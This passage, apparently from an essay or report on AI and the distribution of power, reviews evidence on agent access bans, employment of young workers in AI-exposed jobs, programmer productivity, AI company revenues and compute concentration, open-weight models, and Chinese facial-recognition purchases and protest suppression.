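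Other companies have made similar decisions. In a column for the Irish news site The Journal, the technology commentator Steve Dempsey (October 2026) writes that Delta Air Lines has stopped agents from booking flights and that Yelp restricts agents' access to its paid data programme. Amazon has blocked Meta's assistant, while Walmart, Gap and other retailers have agreements with Meta that let the assistant shop with them. Dempsey fears that people will end up with agents that can search only their makers' business partners. Such an agent could still save its user time, but it would also be working for its maker.

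Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, has said the bank will block outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts, and Dempsey reports that Citi and Bank of America have followed. Dempsey accepts that banks may be right to keep out software that could empty an account, whatever its instructions. He also asks why a customer may show her finances to an accountant but not to a program. One answer is that an accountant is an identifiable person she can sue, and can't make a thousand transfers in a minute.

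That answer justifies limits on moving money better than it justifies a complete ban. A bank could let an agent read statements and compare interest rates, and still ask the customer to approve every payment. European law already requires banks to give licensed companies access to payment accounts when the customer agrees. A bank that refused to give a licensed company's agent even read-only access would struggle to justify that on security grounds alone, especially if it offered an agent of its own.

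## Data on workers, companies and governments

If AI is shifting power on a large scale, the signs should appear in payrolls, company accounts and government contracts, which record whom employers hire, who earns money from AI and what states buy. AI use in these records was not randomly assigned, so each study has to account for other explanations of its findings.

Income also differs from power. A worker can get a pay rise and still be easier to replace than before, and a company can double its sales without being able to make anybody do anything. The numbers of job openings, rival suppliers and protests are better indicators of who can refuse whom than wages or revenue.

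### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment at American companies that use the payroll firm ADP. The sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at companies that stayed in the data throughout. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much language models could affect their tasks.

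The study found no sign of mass job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The 19 per cent shortfall in the study's headline comes from this gap. For every 100 young people who had exposed jobs in 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026, and there would have been about 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest.

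Older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap. Companies hired fewer young people but didn't dismiss them more often. Base pay changed little, though the data exclude bonuses, overtime and shares. The best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young people's employment comes from the Anthropic Economic Index. Their employment fell most in occupations where users hand tasks over to Claude, with an additional fall of about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in automation. Collaborative use had no clear effect.

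But exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways. The next table compares the most and least exposed groups at companies in the data since 2018, and shows how the gap for young workers changes when the researchers allow for some of these differences. The intervals are based on the study's standard errors.

| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
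| **Nothing** | 17.9 | 11 to 25 |
| **Sensitivity to interest rates** | 17.8 | 10 to 26 |
| **Remote work** | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| **Share of graduates** | 9.1 | −1 to 19 |
| **All three** | 8.0 | −3 to 19 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that this may remove part of AI's effect, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. They may be right, but something unrelated to AI could also have hurt jobs that need a degree.

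The trend before ChatGPT is another difficulty. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose relative to the least exposed jobs, by about 13 points by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, which undid the boom and left it about 17 points below its earlier level. If the end of the boom explained the whole fall, the fall should have stopped in late 2022, but it continued for more than three years.

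The size of the gap is more doubtful than its existence. ADP's customers are larger than typical American companies, and the sample overrepresents exposed jobs. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. In the ADP sample, it was 13.2 points over a comparable period. The national shortfall may therefore be much smaller than 19 per cent.

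### Remote work as a rival explanation

Most jobs that AI can affect can also be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that economists have blamed AI for damage that remote work did. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. Both are harder over a video call, so companies that allow remote work may prefer to hire experienced people.

They tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, from 2017 to 2025. They compared occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure, roughly the gap between carpenters and financial analysts on the remote-work scale. When they looked at AI and remote work separately, each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were juniors. When they included both in one calculation, the effect of remote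 work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Companies and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors, which is better evidence than a score for whether a job could be done remotely.

Other economists have reached similar conclusions. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, David Deming of Harvard points out that junior hiring started to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies had become less likely to hire recent graduates into remote-friendly jobs, and that AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among young workers. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote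 work not AI may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in remote-friendly occupations but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

The timing is strong evidence that AI didn't start the decline, but AI could still have added to it since. The shortfall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, long after the move to remote work. They also found slower growth for young people in exposed jobs that must be done on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation on payroll data, AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. The two teams may disagree mainly because one used payrolls and the other online CVs. Lambert and Schindler say they haven't ruled out strong effects of AI on jobs.

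The effects of remote work and AI may also be hard to separate in principle. Deming argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could handle. If he is right, remote work made those jobs easier to automate, and a calculation that treats remote work and AI as competing causes will attribute some of AI's effect to remote work.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young people both with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. The institute infers that AI probably isn't behind the weak job market. This is a fair objection to blaming AI for the whole slowdown, but the comparison is too coarse to rule out that AI contributed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among occupations with few graduates, employment was rising in the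 least exposed and falling in the most exposed, so AI may have hurt some people without degrees too.

On balance, young people in jobs exposed to AI have lost ground, and AI has probably contributed recently, but nobody knows how much. The figures mostly concern income, and most people who already had jobs kept their jobs and their pay. The slowdown in hiring is more directly relevant to power, because workers usually get a better deal by threatening to leave, and that threat is weak when few companies are hiring. The evidence doesn't yet match the theories in which institutions stop needing people, because employers still have more workers in the most exposed occupations than they had in 2022.

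### More code than software

Programmers have adopted AI faster than most people, so their output is a good place to look for gains. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with records of which AI tools they used. It tracked how developers' output changed after they adopted a tool, using similar developers for comparison. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the cumulative gain to 140 per cent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent.

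Most of this gain didn't reach people who might use the software. According to MIT Sloan, the 180 per cent rise in coding led to 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use didn't rise.

Matching can't remove every difference between people who adopt a tool and people who don't. Someone about to start a big project has a good reason to try an AI agent that week, and would have written more code anyway. But this would exaggerate the gain, so it doesn't explain why so little of the extra code became software that people use.

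Demirer and colleagues point to human bottlenecks in the work between writing code and releasing it. By Amdahl's law, these slow steps limit how much AI can speed up the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI became 10 per cent cheaper relative to people, producers would use only about 2.5 per cent more AI relative to human effort. While the bottlenecks last, AI makes the people who do this work more valuable and gives them more bargaining power with employers. The marketplace figures are less encouraging for developers, because more apps now share the same amount of use.

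*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that told its staff to double their output. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone checks before they go into the product. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The order had little effect. Each developer's gains began when she started using AI, and output doubled after about nine months of use.

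The developers also worked more. They were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of their activity outside office hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. One extra day a month can't explain twice as many changes, so AI presumably accounts for most of the increase. The study can't show how many of the extra bug fixes repaired faults that AI had introduced, so the company's gain may be smaller than the doubling suggests.

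AI may mainly benefit programmers who are already experienced. *Who is using AI to code?* used a program that recognises AI-written code to examine 30 million contributions by 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States and has raised output by 3.6 per cent. Senior programmers got nearly all of the benefit, and early-career programmers got no detectable benefit. In customer support, by contrast, beginners gained most. The results may differ because code needs someone who can spot its mistakes. If companies are also hiring fewer beginners, for whatever reason, both changes strengthen senior programmers' bargaining position relative to junior ones.

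### Whether small companies are catching up

The available surveys don't yet show AI helping small companies most, though in principle it could, because an agent that does the bookkeeping should be worth more to a firm with no bookkeeper than to one with a whole department. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of firms answering yes to the US Census Bureau's question about AI use rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Most American firms are small, so this figure mainly describes small businesses.

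McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, surveyed companies for *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026). Among those with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Rolling out agents is much more demanding than using some AI somewhere, yet the share of large companies that report doing it is higher than the share of American firms in general that report any use of AI. The share of large companies has also grown slightly faster, even after allowing for the different periods. Small firms are therefore probably behind and may be falling further behind, but settling this would require asking companies of every size the same question.

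Being ahead in adopting AI hasn't clearly made companies more profitable. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. One possible reason is that a company gains little from a tool its competitors also have. If they all cut their prices, customers benefit, while every company pays the AI supplier.

### Companies that build AI

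AI companies' revenue has grown very fast, but the figures vary in quality. The companies often report "annualised" revenue, which scales up a recent period's figure to a full year.

| | Amount | How reliable |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, annualised revenue** | $6 billion (2024), over $20 billion (2025) | Unaudited, from the company |
| **OpenAI, September 2026** | Near $70 billion | Unaudited, from unnamed sources |
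| **Anthropic, end of July 2026** | Over $65 billion | Unaudited, from an unnamed source |
| **Nvidia, revenue in one quarter** | $96.2 billion | Published results of a listed company |
| **Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta** | $410 billion (2025), about $725 billion (2026) | The 2026 figure is a plan |

Sherwood News reported the earlier OpenAI figures, which came from the company's finance chief. Axios reported the latest OpenAI figure, and Reuters reported Anthropic's. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) covers Nvidia's results, and Tom's Hardware published the Financial Times's totals for capital spending.

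If these numbers are roughly right, AI companies are passing much of the money on to their suppliers. Nvidia took in $89 billion from data centres in that quarter. At that rate, its annual revenue from data centres would be more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic receive from all their customers. A company can also have enormous sales without making a profit, and still depend on investors to pay for its next model.

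The concentration of computing power is better evidence of corporate power than revenue is. Few organisations can spend on the scale of the four companies in the table, and one chip maker supplies much of what they buy. A start-up that wants to train a large model usually has to rent machines from one of these four or a few other companies, and its supplier may also be a competitor. The supplier can raise the price, give its own projects priority or refuse to rent. The spending figures show which companies could do this, but not whether any have.

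AI companies and their backers have also begun spending money to try to gain political influence. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Silicon Valley investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, were putting more than $100 million into a campaign network opposed to strict AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to a group on the other side. Some of this spending will cancel out, and the amounts don't show whether it will change any laws.

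In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work that counts as led by Claude. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it benefits from a high number because it sells Claude. The 26 per cent figure therefore means little by itself, but a constant bias in the ratings could not easily explain such a steep rise.

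Researchers at AI companies have had unusual influence over their employers because they are scarce and can leave. If the measure is even partly right, and Claude can do a growing part of their work, researchers at Anthropic lose some of that influence. Claude doesn't gain it, since Anthropic decides what the research is for and can stop it.

### Cheaper models and free ones

AI companies would have much more power if nobody else could offer similar models. But several companies publish the weights of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in October 2025 that the best of these open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall.

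In 2026, the best open models still trail the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gives the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58 on its index of general ability. Xiaomi says that its open MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 46.3, just ahead of two other Chinese models. The best closed models scored 53 in early September, so the top score rose five points in about three weeks. The index doesn't measure how much the gap matters for a particular job. Somebody who wants help with a tax form may not notice it, while a company trying to break into a well-defended network probably would.

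Prices have fallen too. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the cost of matching GPT-4 on a set of advanced science questions had been falling by a factor of about 40 a year. The best models may stay expensive, but models that match last year's best soon become cheap.

Both trends limit what AI companies can demand. If a hospital's supplier doubles the price, the hospital could switch to a free model, and nobody can withdraw a model it has already downloaded. Having this option strengthens users' bargaining position even if they never switch. Free models do less to reduce dependence on suppliers of computing power, because the hospital still needs a machine to run the model and may end up renting one from the same few companies. The supply of free models also depends on companies, at present mostly Chinese ones, continuing to give them away.

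### Facial recognition and protest in China

Coercion is the plainest form of *power over*, and the best evidence on AI and coercion comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities prevent unrest. They collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats from news reports between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies.

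Simply comparing cities would be misleading, because police buy more surveillance where people protest more. The cities with the most cameras might therefore also have the most protests, even if the cameras worked perfectly. To separate cause from effect, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people turn out to protest but which the police can't influence. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, local weather helped predict whether a prefecture, an area usually centred on a city, would have unrest too. An algorithm chose the most useful predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations.

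The first test based on the weather showed that unrest leads to purchases. When the weather raised unrest by one standard deviation, the number of facial-recognition contracts rose by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations in the next quarter. A plain comparison that leaves out the weather gives about 0.20.

They then tested whether the purchases work by checking whether weather that normally brings unrest brought less of it where the police had already bought more AI. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather caused a quarter less unrest, so if it would normally lead to four extra incidents, there would be about three. Surveillance cameras made no difference by themselves, but cameras and facial recognition together cut the weather's effect on unrest by at least half.

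Unlike the weather, AI purchases weren't random, so prefectures that bought more AI may also have had more informers or better local government. Beraja and colleagues checked for such differences in several ways. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies didn't reduce unrest, so enthusiasm for technology doesn't explain the result. Neither does past unrest or police hiring. The finding that AI reduced unrest is still less certain than the finding about purchases, and in two of its four main versions it is statistically significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. News reports could also miss unrest if the police had become better at keeping it quiet, though the researchers say that China's censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest.

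Facial recognition here is strictly a tool, because it matches a face to a name and officers decide how to act on the match. All of the added power went to the state, and people who wanted to protest lost some of theirs.

The study also gives some support to the theory that AI frees rulers from depending on people. A year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks. Officers may be less likely to hesitate over an order when they work from a list of names than when they face a crowd of neighbours. But the police were still hiring, and the study doesn't measure whether officers became less likely to refuse orders.

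The companies that sold the systems also gained. Within two years of winning their first contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, they had developed about 10 more software products, an increase of 49 per cent. Many of these were for commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Security contracts can come with large amounts of government data, which a company can reuse to build products for shops or banks. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can support each other, but they don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

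Other governments are buying the same technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later paper by the same group, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. These imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions. The paper can't show whether the technology helped cause the decline, because a government that is already becoming more repressive has good reason to buy it.
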